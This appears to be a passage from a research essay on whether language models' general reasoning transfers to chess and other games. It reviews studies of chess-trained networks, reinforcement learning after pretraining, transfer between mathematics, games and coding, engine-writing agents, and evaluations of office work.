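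win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a win percentage of about 59, and an advantage of three pawns to about 75. The network receives a position and one possible move, and learns to predict which of 128 bands the win percentage falls into. To play a game, it evaluates each move on a list of legal moves and plays the one with the highest predicted value, so it never makes an illegal move.

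| Player | Lichess rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1755 | 66.5% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the evaluations | 2713 | 99.8% |

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people, which is grandmaster level on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why it did much worse against programs. People resign when they are clearly losing, even in games the network might have failed to win, and programs may be better at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes. People on Lichess also seldom play programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable.

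The network played without searching through continuations, except when it and Stockfish both gave each of its five best moves more than a 99 per cent chance of winning. It then played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. Without this help, it sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game. Memorisation cannot explain its success at puzzles, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

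The smallest network is perhaps the most relevant to transfer. It had 9 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model, and could only play chess, but it was rated about 300 points higher than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Strong chess evidently doesn't require general ability if there is enough chess data, so good play by a language model after extensive chess training doesn't demonstrate general ability.

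The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Small networks trained only to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, while similar networks trained on evaluations of every legal move solved 83.3 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the amount of data, because a position yields about 29 evaluations but only one best move. An ordinary game record is a still poorer source, because it contains one move per position, chosen by a person who may have blundered, and usually no information about the alternatives.

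The design of the network also affects playing strength. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer adapted to chess. When it replaced a network of about the same size in the engine Leela Chess Zero, the engine gained more than 100 rating points. A general-purpose language model has neither the evaluations nor the adapted design.

### A language model with an engine's network inside

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a Princeton system that connects a language model to a chess network. The language model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and had little or no chess-specific training beforehand. The chess network, a Leela network, already plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. New layers between the two let the language model use the Leela network's internal activity as it writes.

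The Leela network's activity consists of lists of numbers, which the language model cannot interpret at first. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers a program could check. The questions progressed from identifying the piece on a given square to identifying the legal moves after a series of up to eight moves. The system then learned to explain its choices by training on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. At that stage its rating was 1782.

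Seven further rounds raised the rating to 2697. In each round, the system proposed three moves in a position and analysed the position after each one. Another language model combined these analyses into a single explanation, and Stockfish removed cases where the new analysis recommended a worse line than the old one. The system then trained on the remaining explanations so that it could reach similar conclusions without the separate analyses.

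In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201, both with high reasoning. These ratings are rough because they come from 32 games per model. Queen's rating fell by 105 points in one round before rising again, which may just be luck.

Bhaskar and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered. They compared the results after the training on explanations but before the seven rounds of improvement.

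| Version | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Full system at this stage | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without the Leela network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Without the training on chess questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The fair comparison for the Leela network is therefore between 1782 and 514, not between 2697 and 514. The figure of 514 is imprecise, because the calculation assigns it to any player that loses all 32 games. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, and by the Elo formula a player rated 1200 would also lose every game about nine times in ten. The puzzle results are better evidence that both reduced versions were very weak.

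Queen shows that a system built around a language model can play at grandmaster level, but much of its chess knowledge came from the Leela network and Stockfish. Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether the system merely copied the Leela network's preferred move, using positions with at least five nearly equal moves. It chose a different move 53.8 per cent of the time. The test is lenient because the choice hardly matters in such positions.

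The general knowledge of a leading language model also contributed little. Another version used templates describing Stockfish's analysis for its first explanations, with no text from GPT-5.6 Sol. It started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds of improvement, while the ordinary version had reached 2346.

The second row of the table shows that a language model can have some chess training and still play terribly. This model went through the programme of chess questions and the explanations, but without the Leela network. C1-4B, a language model of similar size with different chess-specific training, lost all 32 games in the main test. Small language models may need far more chess data than either received.

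### Pretraining before reinforcement learning

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* describes experiments that trained language models on chess using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that has worked very well in mathematics. The models improved, but their gains levelled off well below expert play. Giving partial credit for reasonable moves, instead of rewarding only the best one, often helped. Training some models on o3's chess reasoning before reinforcement learning made their own reasoning more orderly, but their accuracy levelled off at about the same point.

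The researchers blame a lack of chess in pretraining, and suggest that the method succeeds in mathematics because pretraining text contains so much mathematics. Their experiment could not test this because they did not control the models' pretraining data.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did control it, by training their own models from the beginning. They used transformers with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. The training had three stages:

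1. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the moves of human games on Lichess.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. These continuations came from the pretrained models themselves, and consisted only of moves, with no English.
3. In reinforcement learning, it attempted puzzles. The reward was 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

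By stopping pretraining at different points and then applying reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues could measure how much the early training mattered. Their measure of pretraining is the loss on games that the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.5, and 0.22 if it gave each one a probability of 0.8.

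Lower loss before reinforcement learning went with better puzzle results afterwards. When Shen and colleagues compared models after the same amount of reinforcement learning, ranking them by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzle score. The rank correlation was 0.93 in size after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after the largest amount (1 would be a perfect match). They summarise the relationship as

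puzzle score = f(loss) + g × log10(C / C_ref)

where C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The term f(loss) is the score that the model reaches at the reference amount. The term g is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. If g were 0.05, for example, spending ten times as much would raise the share of puzzles solved by 5 percentage points. Models that had trained on more games had a larger g, so they also improved faster.

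A model with little chess knowledge therefore scores lower after a given amount of reinforcement learning and improves more slowly. The formula describes the range that Shen and colleagues tested, but it does not hold when a model already solves nearly all the puzzles.

On easy puzzles, the right move was usually among the model's top three before reinforcement learning, and training made it more likely. On hard ones, training sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5 per cent, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that the model already preferred. As a result, the models solved more puzzles at the first attempt, but the larger ones improved little or not at all at solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. The models also learned to consider more moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with solutions longer than five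 moves.

Reinforcement learning can make a rare move more common, which qualifies the idea that it cannot add anything new. A move with a probability of 2 per cent turns up often enough over thousands of attempts for the reward to strengthen it. But a move that the model never tries cannot earn a reward, and this would presumably happen more often with general-purpose language models that had little chess in their pretraining.

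Fine-tuning on chess data before reinforcement learning can also help. *ChessArena* did this with its Qwen3-8B-Chess, and Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) did it with different kinds of chess data in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. Their best model, with 7 billion parameters, beat the leading open reasoning models at chess. Training the model to directly name the best move led to the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning its written reasoning often contradicted the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves gave similar strength and more consistent reasoning. A chess-trained model can therefore play well even when its moves don't come from its written reasoning.

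Shen and colleagues repeated the central part of their study with mathematics. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text, and applied reinforcement learning to 14 versions saved during pretraining. Longer pretraining again led to better results and faster improvement. In both subjects, success in reinforcement learning depended on how much of that subject the model had learned in pretraining. The mathematics model was separate from the chess models, so this doesn't show that skill transfers from one subject to the other.

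### What limited transfer predicts

Supporters of the argument from weak chess can accept all of these results, because limited transfer predicts that models would become strong at chess only after chess-specific training. They would expect a model with broadly useful reasoning skills to gain some of its chess skill from mathematics and code, and not to need billions of evaluated moves.

The data explanation also creates a problem for people who use it to defend the models. If models play chess badly because they have seen little of it, their strength in mathematics presumably comes from having seen a great deal of mathematics. Excellent results in several subjects would then reflect heavy training in each one, and would be weak evidence of how the models would perform in a subject that no laboratory has worked on.

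This reply is strong against the claim that transfer is immediate, but much weaker against the claim that learning ability transfers, because even a model that learns chess unusually quickly still needs chess training. None of the studies above compared how quickly models learn chess with and without prior training in mathematics.

Another limitation of the results of Ruoss and colleagues and of Bhaskar and colleagues is that they show only that enough chess training produces strong play. To discount language models' poor play as evidence against transfer, a critic has to show that even a system with excellent general reasoning would play badly without such training. The models' poor play cannot show this, because their ability to reason outside familiar subjects is what is in dispute.

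The successes of chess-trained systems therefore have little direct effect in the earlier Bayesian example. Suppose a model with extensive chess training would play well with probability 0.95 whether or not transfer was strong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so seeing the model play well does not change the probability that transfer is strong. The work on reinforcement learning matters somewhat more. It suggests that a model needs considerable prior knowledge of chess before practice helps much, which makes weak play more likely even if transfer is strong.

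### Telling "never trained" from "cannot transfer"

Some observations would separate the two explanations, and others cannot.

| Observation | Strong transfer, but too little chess practice | Little transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A model without chess training plays badly | Likely if chess requires practice | Likely |
| A model plays well after extensive chess training | Likely | Likely |
| Training on mathematics and code alone improves a model's chess | Likely, though the gain may be small | Unlikely |
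| A model trained in mathematics learns chess faster than an otherwise identical one | Likely | Unlikely |
| A model plays well although its developer removed all chess from its data | Possible | Very unlikely |

Most of the published evidence falls in the first two rows. The third and fourth require a controlled comparison. Let R(m, d) be a model's rating after an amount m of mathematical training and an amount d of chess training. Then

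immediate transfer = R(m, 0) − R(0, 0)

extra learning = [R(m, d) − R(m, 0)] − [R(0, d) − R(0, 0)]

Suppose chess training improves a model without mathematics training from 300 to 1,200 points, and a copy with mathematics training from 400 to 1,700. The immediate transfer is 100 points, the gap between the two models before chess training. The second model also gains 1,300 points from chess training, compared with 900 for the first, so the extra learning is 400 points.

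Shen and colleagues trained their chess models only on moves, but they already have most of what such an experiment requires. A follow-up could pretrain some models on the same chess games mixed with mathematics, and others on the games mixed with unrelated text. The main limitation would be size. A model with 1 billion parameters is not excellent at mathematics, so a negative result would be weak evidence about the leading models.

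A cheaper experiment would give the same chess training to a pretrained language model and to a copy with random weights. If the pretrained model learned no faster, its general pretraining would not have helped it learn chess. If it learned faster, the cause could still be the chess games in its pretraining text, so the researchers would have to remove those games before pretraining.

Comparisons between models of different sizes don't show whether general ability improves chess play, because a larger model may simply learn more from the same games. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that larger models in the GPT-4 family solved more chess puzzles even without fine-tuning. These models presumably all learned from the same games, so the larger models' greater general ability could explain the difference. But the networks of Ruoss and colleagues also improved with size, and they were trained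 only on chess.

How much a model's play depends on the format is another clue to where its skill comes from. Carlini's test with bizarre game histories suggests that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned to continue game records, which points to chess data as the source. The leading models of 2026 can play well from a FEN position, where there may be no game record to continue. This is more consistent with general reasoning, but it is also consistent with deliberate training on FEN puzzles.

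The laboratories could remove much of this uncertainty by disclosing how they train on chess, but they seldom publish anything about chess in their training data. Even OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 gives only the players' minimum rating, not the number of games or their share of the data, and it doesn't cover later models. It would also be useful to know whether chess was among the tasks used for reinforcement learning.

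The laboratories could also test transfer directly without revealing their data. They routinely save copies of a model during training, so they could compare the chess play of a copy from just before a period of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with that of a copy from just after it. Both copies would have had the same chess data in pretraining. If that period included no chess, any difference in play would come from the training on mathematics and code.

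## Experiments on transfer between domains

Researchers outside the large laboratories can run controlled experiments on transfer with small models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models discussed below have between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* starts from the base model Qwen3-14B-Base. One copy received reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Another received supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote for the same problems.

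| Test (per cent correct) | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

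After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the model scored 15 percentage points higher in science and 11 points higher in programming, which is cross-domain transfer. The fine-tuned copy learned almost as much mathematics but became worse at programming and far worse at following instructions.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning makes a model copy another model's text word for word, which changes its behaviour everywhere, while reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives. The study checked this by measuring how far each copy's predictions had moved from the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

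KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the models agree exactly. On instruction-following prompts it was 0.019 for the copy with reinforcement learning and 0.283 for a version fine-tuned on solutions without extended reasoning. When asked to write a resignation email, a fine-tuned model even produced "Hmm" and "Wait", habits it had picked up from mathematics.

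The study summarizes its results with a transferability index. For each group of tests, it averages the relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score. The index for a group outside mathematics is that group's average divided by the average for mathematics, times 100. The copy trained with reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6 on other reasoning tests, which makes the transfer look almost as large as the gain in mathematics.

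That figure depends heavily on the planning test, where the score rose sixfold. Without that test, the index would be about 15. The untrained model scored 10.7 per cent on the planning test, which is multiple choice. Guessing would score higher even with nine options per question, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. The raw scores are a better guide than the index, which was 741.5 for the model fine-tuned without extended reasoning, mainly because that model's gain in mathematics, the denominator, was tiny.

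The study's broader finding that most models strong in mathematics fail to transfer their gains also needs qualification. Of the 15 other models for which the study lists index values, 14 improved on reasoning tests outside mathematics. The failures were mostly on tasks such as conversation and following instructions, where all nine fine-tuned models got worse and five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved. Chess surely has more in common with the reasoning tests than with these tasks.

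Other experiments have found less transfer. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised accuracy in mathematics by 1.74 percentage points and lowered it in other domains by 0.31. This early gain was too small to leave much to transfer, but accuracy in other domains stayed below its starting point even as the gain in mathematics grew.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. On a logic test, the model trained on logic reached about 97 per cent, while models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at roughly 30 per cent. The paper suggests that logic and puzzles are rare in pretraining text, so a model needs direct practice at them. If the same is true of chess, a model could become excellent at mathematics and remain weak at chess, as in the original argument.

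In the same paper, a model trained on mathematics and then on science finished 2.5 points higher in science than one trained only on science. This result bears on whether learning ability transfers, but it does not show that the first model learned science faster, because some or all of its lead may have existed before the science training began. Research on chess needs the same kind of comparison, between a model trained on another subject before chess and one trained only on chess.

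*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and coding nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. Gains after mathematical training may therefore not come from the mathematical content. The most natural explanation is that both kinds of training bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining. That would still count as transfer under the definition used here, but it would improve chess play only to the extent that the model had already learned some chess in pretraining.

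### From chess to other subjects

*ChessArena* trained Qwen3-8B on chess and then tested it on other subjects. The model first learned from conversations about chess, and then from reasoning that language models had written during games in the arena, filtered to keep good moves. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of up to 1 for each move:

reward = 0.1 (correct format) + 0.3 (legal move) + 0.6 (one of Stockfish's top three moves)

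The resulting model, Qwen3-8B-Chess, was much better at chess than the original when the prompt listed the legal moves. Its rating rose from 1335 to 1776 on ChessArena's scale, where the random mover is rated 1524 and Maia-1100 is rated 2220. It solved 10.5 per cent of a set of puzzles, up from 1.4 per cent. Without the list, its rating was 1472, below the random mover's. All 16 games it played without the list ended because one side failed to give a legal move, so they provide little evidence of how well it chose between legal moves.

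*ChessArena* says in its introduction that chess training also substantially improved performance in coding, mathematics and logical reasoning. The scores in its appendix support this only for logical reasoning.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 25.9% | 18.6% | 25.2% |
| Fine-tuning on chess | 30.4% | 15.4% | 27.5% |
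| Fine-tuning on chess, then reinforcement learning on chess | 48.0% | 19.3% | 25.2% |
| Fine-tuning on chess, then reinforcement learning on mathematics | 42.4% | 19.7% | 25.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 28.0% | 21.3% | 25.2% |

Full chess training raised the mathematics score by 0.7 points and left the programming score unchanged. Scores on two other programming tests fell slightly. Mixing some chess into reinforcement learning on other subjects raised the LiveCodeBench score by 1.5 points in one comparison and 2.3 in another. The scores appear to be fractions of 131 problems, so these gains would be two and three problems.

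In ZebraLogic, the solver uses a set of clues to work out who lives in which house, what job each person has, and so on. The score on medium-sized puzzles rose from 12.1 to 55.4 per cent, a large gain in logic. Both models in the last two rows of the table had reinforcement learning on mathematics, but only one had first trained on chess, and it scored 14 points higher.

The gain may come from learning to write out an analysis in order rather than from chess itself. The fine-tuning data included explanations by other models, and learning from these could help with logic puzzles whatever the explanations are about. *ChessArena* ran its tests with Qwen3-8B's extended reasoning switched off, so the original model had plenty of room to improve in this way. In the examples it prints, the model divided a puzzle into steps after chess training and checked its solution against every clue, which fits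 this explanation. Fine-tuning another copy on the same models' explanations of a different subject, such as history, would show how much of the gain depends on chess.

The model in the last row of the table was trained on 10,000 mathematics problems and no added chess. Comparing its chess play with that of Qwen3-8B without this training would have tested the original argument directly, by measuring immediate transfer from mathematics to chess. *ChessArena* reports the model's scores on the other subjects but not on chess.

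Such a comparison would need many games. If each copy plays n games against opponents of about its own strength, and there are few draws, the 95 per cent margin on the difference between their ratings is about

1.96 × √2 × 347 / √n

If each model plays 30 games, the margin of error is 176 Elo points either way. Reducing it to 50 points would take about 370 games per model. A test of the usual size would therefore not reliably detect a modest effect of mathematics training on chess.

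Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a specialist coding model in the same arena, had the lowest rating of all, 1009, even with the list of legal moves. However, nearly all its losses were forfeits, and it differs from the other models in more than its coding practice, so its result is weak evidence that specialising in code does little for chess in a small model.

### From simple games to mathematics

Two groups of researchers have trained models on games much simpler than chess and then tested them on mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. It received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

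One side often has a built-in advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Rewarding every win equally would partly reward the model for being on the better side. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted a running average b, kept separately for each game and side:

advantage = result − b

If the first player's average result is 0.4, a win as first player counts for 0.6 and a loss counts for −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and its scores on other subjects fell.

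The table gives the average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. None of their problems appeared in the game training.

| Starting model | Before | After playing games | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% | +10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | +1.4 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on 25,000 games played by a stronger model also improved its score, but only to 39.7 per cent. Training it against an opponent that moved at random did not help, which suggests that practice at answering in the right format was not enough by itself.

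Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits from the games that are also useful in mathematics. A language model acting as judge examined game records and mathematics solutions from late in training, and found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of the game records and 71 per cent of the solutions. The similar percentages give some support to this explanation, but case analysis is common in mathematics anyway.

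In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on two games. In one, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten grid, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In the other, it has to say whether an object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Training on both games raised its average score from 47.7 to 50.6 per cent in mathematics, from 44.8 to 57.1 per cent in geometry, and from 54.9 to 81.7 per cent on questions about scenes made of blocks.

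The controls are the best part of this experiment. Training on the snake game alone raised the average over the three groups of tests from 49.1 to 62.3 per cent. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones, the average was only 49.4 per cent, so the gain depended on the model learning something true about the game. Supervised fine-tuning on the same game data lowered the average to 47.2 per cent, much as fine-tuning on mathematics had harmed performance in other subjects in the Qwen3-14B experiment.

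The prompts in the snake game also contained mathematical hints, such as advice to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without these hints, the model scored 48.0 per cent in mathematics, only 0.3 points above the untrained model. It kept nearly all of its gain on the block scenes and about half of its gain in geometry. Skill at the game therefore seems to have transferred mainly to spatial questions, and most of the small gain in mathematics depended on the hints.

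Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a version of the same base model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. That lead comes entirely from one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8 per cent and the base model 45.6 per cent. A drop that large looks more like a failure to give readable answers than ignorance of geometry. MM-Eureka was slightly ahead on the other test.

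Later papers also train models on games. *Stratagem* (2026) found that training on several games gave better results on six of nine tests than training on any single game. *GameSmith* (2026) applies self-play to synthesised games instead of a fixed set.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training in one domain never improves performance in another. They are weaker evidence about chess because they show transfer from games to mathematics, not the reverse. Practice at games could teach a model to compare cases, which helps in mathematics, but practice in mathematics doesn't teach it which chess positions are good.

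### What small models can and cannot show

Experiments on small open models can show that transfer exists, but they are much less useful for estimating how much occurs in a leading model.

The game training used by Liu and colleagues might add very little to a leading model. Their two base models gained about ten points, while DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already trained on reasoning, gained 1.4. Before the game training, Qwen3-4B-Base won only 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 24.5 per cent for random moves. After the training, it won 59.5 per cent against Gemini across six games, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version won 57.6 per cent without it. Some of the base model's improvement was therefore probably basic competence at reasoning and giving valid answers, which a leading model already has.

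Transfer can also be hard to detect in small models. Given a list of legal moves, the original Qwen3-8B chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 13.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than random choice would. Without the list, only 9.8 per cent of its moves were legal. Mathematical training could make such a model better at reasoning without affecting its chess, because it would still misread the board. A larger model that already reads the board reliably could use the improvement.

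The amount and variety of training differ too. The Qwen3-14B experiment used 140 steps of reinforcement learning on one subject, whereas the leading laboratories train for longer and on many subjects. More variety might produce more general habits, though longer training on a single subject might make them less general, as *Breaking Barriers* found. A result from a small model is therefore a reason to look for the same effect in a leading model, but it does not measure the effect there.

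### Writing an engine instead of playing

A model that codes well can also play chess by writing an engine and letting the engine choose the moves. Chessdom contrasts language models' blunders in play with their skill at writing chess programs.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Coding Agents Build Chess Engines From Scratch* describes an experiment in 12 programming languages. With little guidance and no design document, the agents produced working engines in a wide range of languages, and some of the engines were rated above 2000. The languages included COBOL, a business language from the 1950s, and LaTeX, which people normally use to typeset documents.

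People working with AI have built stronger engines. In June 2026, Matovic wrote in *YATT* about Sable 1.6, which its developer had built in a week with AI assistance. The developer estimated its rating at about 3200 on the CCRL engine scale. Its strength cannot be credited to a model alone, and Matovic places it in a "Centaur phase" of programming, in which people and machines work together. Even so, an engine of that strength would easily beat any language model in the December 2026 ratings.

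There is a reasonable case for calling this transfer. The model uses its training in programming to produce strong chess, without having to be taught to judge positions, and a person who solved a problem by writing software would get credit for solving it. The sliding puzzle that Claude solved by writing a program is a smaller example. Programming also suits chess, because even a slow engine can check tens of thousands of short sequences of moves in about a second.

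The objection to counting a model's chess engine as evidence of transfer is that the task has changed from playing chess to writing software. Programming an engine does not make someone a stronger player, and the model's own judgement of positions may be as poor as before. The model may also have learned chess programming from the public source code of Stockfish and many other engines, in which case the result would be an example of skill within programming.

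Which view is right depends on the claim under test. Premise 4 of the original argument is that general ability should show in a model's chess, and an engine's moves are poor evidence of how the model itself reasons. The engine is more relevant to the broader claim about unfamiliar jobs, because an employer who allows software would care whether the work gets done, and writing a program is often a good way to do it. Chess suits this approach unusually well, though, because unlike most jobs it has exact rules and lets a program try out moves without consequence.

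*CWM ICLR26* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a program that simulates a game and corrects it until it passes a set of tests. A standard search procedure then uses the program to try out possible continuations and pick a move. If a model could do this for a newly invented game with no published engine, its success would be hard to attribute to memorised code, although much of the playing strength would still come from the search.

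## Tests with other games of little economic value

Chess is an awkward test of transfer because language models are trained on so much text about it. Researchers have therefore also tested models on card games, video games and a game whose name they keep secret. Developers make little money from a model's ability to play any of these games, which makes good scores easier to interpret but bad scores harder.

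### Why a game that earns nothing can be informative

AI companies train their models hardest on skills that customers pay for, such as coding, so a high coding score could come from general ability or from extensive training on coding. Developers have much less reason to train a model for a board game, so a good score there is more likely to come from general ability.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model does well at a task if it has high general ability or if its developer trained it for the task, and badly otherwise. Let t be the probability that the developer trained it for the task, whatever its general ability. If the chance of high general ability was 0.5 beforehand, a good score raises it to

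P(high general ability | good score) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × t) = 1 / (1 + t)

The value of t might be 0.9 for a commercially valuable skill and 0.1 for a game with no commercial value. The probability would then rise only to 0.53 for the skill, compared with 0.91 for the game. Both values of t are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

A bad score at a game of little economic value is weaker evidence against transfer, because if nobody trained the model for the game, lack of practice may be the whole explanation. Lack of practice can't explain a failure that follows heavy training. The third premise of the argument from weak chess, that laboratories have little reason to train for chess, therefore makes good chess stronger evidence for transfer but weakens the argument's own evidence, which is bad chess.

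The premise is also less secure for games that are public benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists two newer game tests, EBR-bench and Mystery Game Puzzles, alongside Chess Puzzles in its general index, so a company can improve its place on the index slightly by doing better on any of them. Companies also advertise game scores. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, alongside its results in mathematics and cybersecurity. A near-perfect score may help to sell the model even though hardly anyone needs it to solve those games.

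Games may also be indirectly useful to developers. Training on simple games has made small models better at mathematics, so a company might train on many games to improve other skills.

### A game with a secret name

*Mystery Game Puzzles* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses 100 positions from a puzzle-oriented variant of a well-known game, and otherwise closely follows Epoch AI's chess puzzles. To discourage training for the test, Epoch AI does not name the game and withholds the prompt, the example positions and the models' transcripts, any of which could identify it.

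This makes the test a useful control for chess. Training a model on chess puzzles and nothing similar should raise its chess score but leave its score on the mystery game about the same, while better general reasoning should raise both scores.

Comparing one model's two scores isn't enough, because one game may simply be harder than the other. Comparing two models, A and B, removes most of this problem:

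D = (chess score of A − chess score of B) − (mystery score of A − mystery score of B)

Suppose A scores 60 per cent in chess and 50 per cent in the mystery game, while B scores 40 and 45 per cent. A leads by 20 percentage points in chess and 5 in the mystery game, so D is 15 percentage points. A's larger lead in chess could mean that A had more chess-specific training.

With only 100 puzzles per game, however, each score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. The 95 per cent margin on D can be as large as 20 points, so a difference of 15 could be due to chance. The test can clearly detect only a large amount of chess-specific training.

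The test is also limited because the mystery game is famous. Models have presumably read about the original game, and perhaps about the variant, so success could still draw on recall. Like the chess puzzles, the test requires one answer per position, so it is evidence about immediate transfer and not about how quickly a model could learn the game.

### Games and paid work

Epoch AI gives practical reasons for testing models on chess, even though chess has little broader significance. Puzzles are cheap to run because a program generates them and each one usually takes a single request to the model. Epoch AI also regards them as a "lite" version of more involved video game tests. Neither reason implies that a model that plays chess badly will do badly at office work.

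Epoch AI has separately tested models on its own office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Six models each had one attempt at every task, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead. Their chess results did not predict this, since Astra had done much better at chess, although Fable 5.1's chess record on its high setting covers only four games.

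Strong general scores don't guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index. In the earlier round, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended ones, such as designing an informative experiment. Games have exact rules and a clear measure of success, so they resemble the tasks models already do well.

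Laboratories keep paying to train models on specific work tasks, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, infers that they expect their models to go on generalising poorly. Whole companies now build reinforcement learning environments in which a model practises using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to practise with every program they might use, because they can pick up an unfamiliar one at work. If models could soon do the same, most of this training would be pointless.

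One of Patel's examples is a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that a model could easily be trained to classify such images. Patel accepts this but thinks that building a separate training programme for each such task would cost more than it saved, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job contains a great many small tasks like this one.

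One reply is that teaching a model a skill once can be cheaper than having every copy learn it on the job. Suppose a model needs $10 of computing per customer to learn a new program, and a million customers use that program. Learning on the job would cost $10 million. If training the model in advance costs $2 million, a company should do so, even though the model could have learned the program quickly by itself.

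Patel anticipates this reply and agrees with it for common tools such as browsers, but he objects that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which nobody can teach in advance. That may well be true. However, training on browsers and spreadsheets makes commercial sense whether models generalise well or badly, so this part of his original evidence is weak evidence of which the laboratories expect.

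The amount of training a model needs is better evidence of how well it generalises. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who describes billions of dollars going to doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers. A model that generalised well should need fewer examples of each skill, so this spending is some evidence of weak generalisation. However, a company might also pay a lot for a small improvement in a valuable product.

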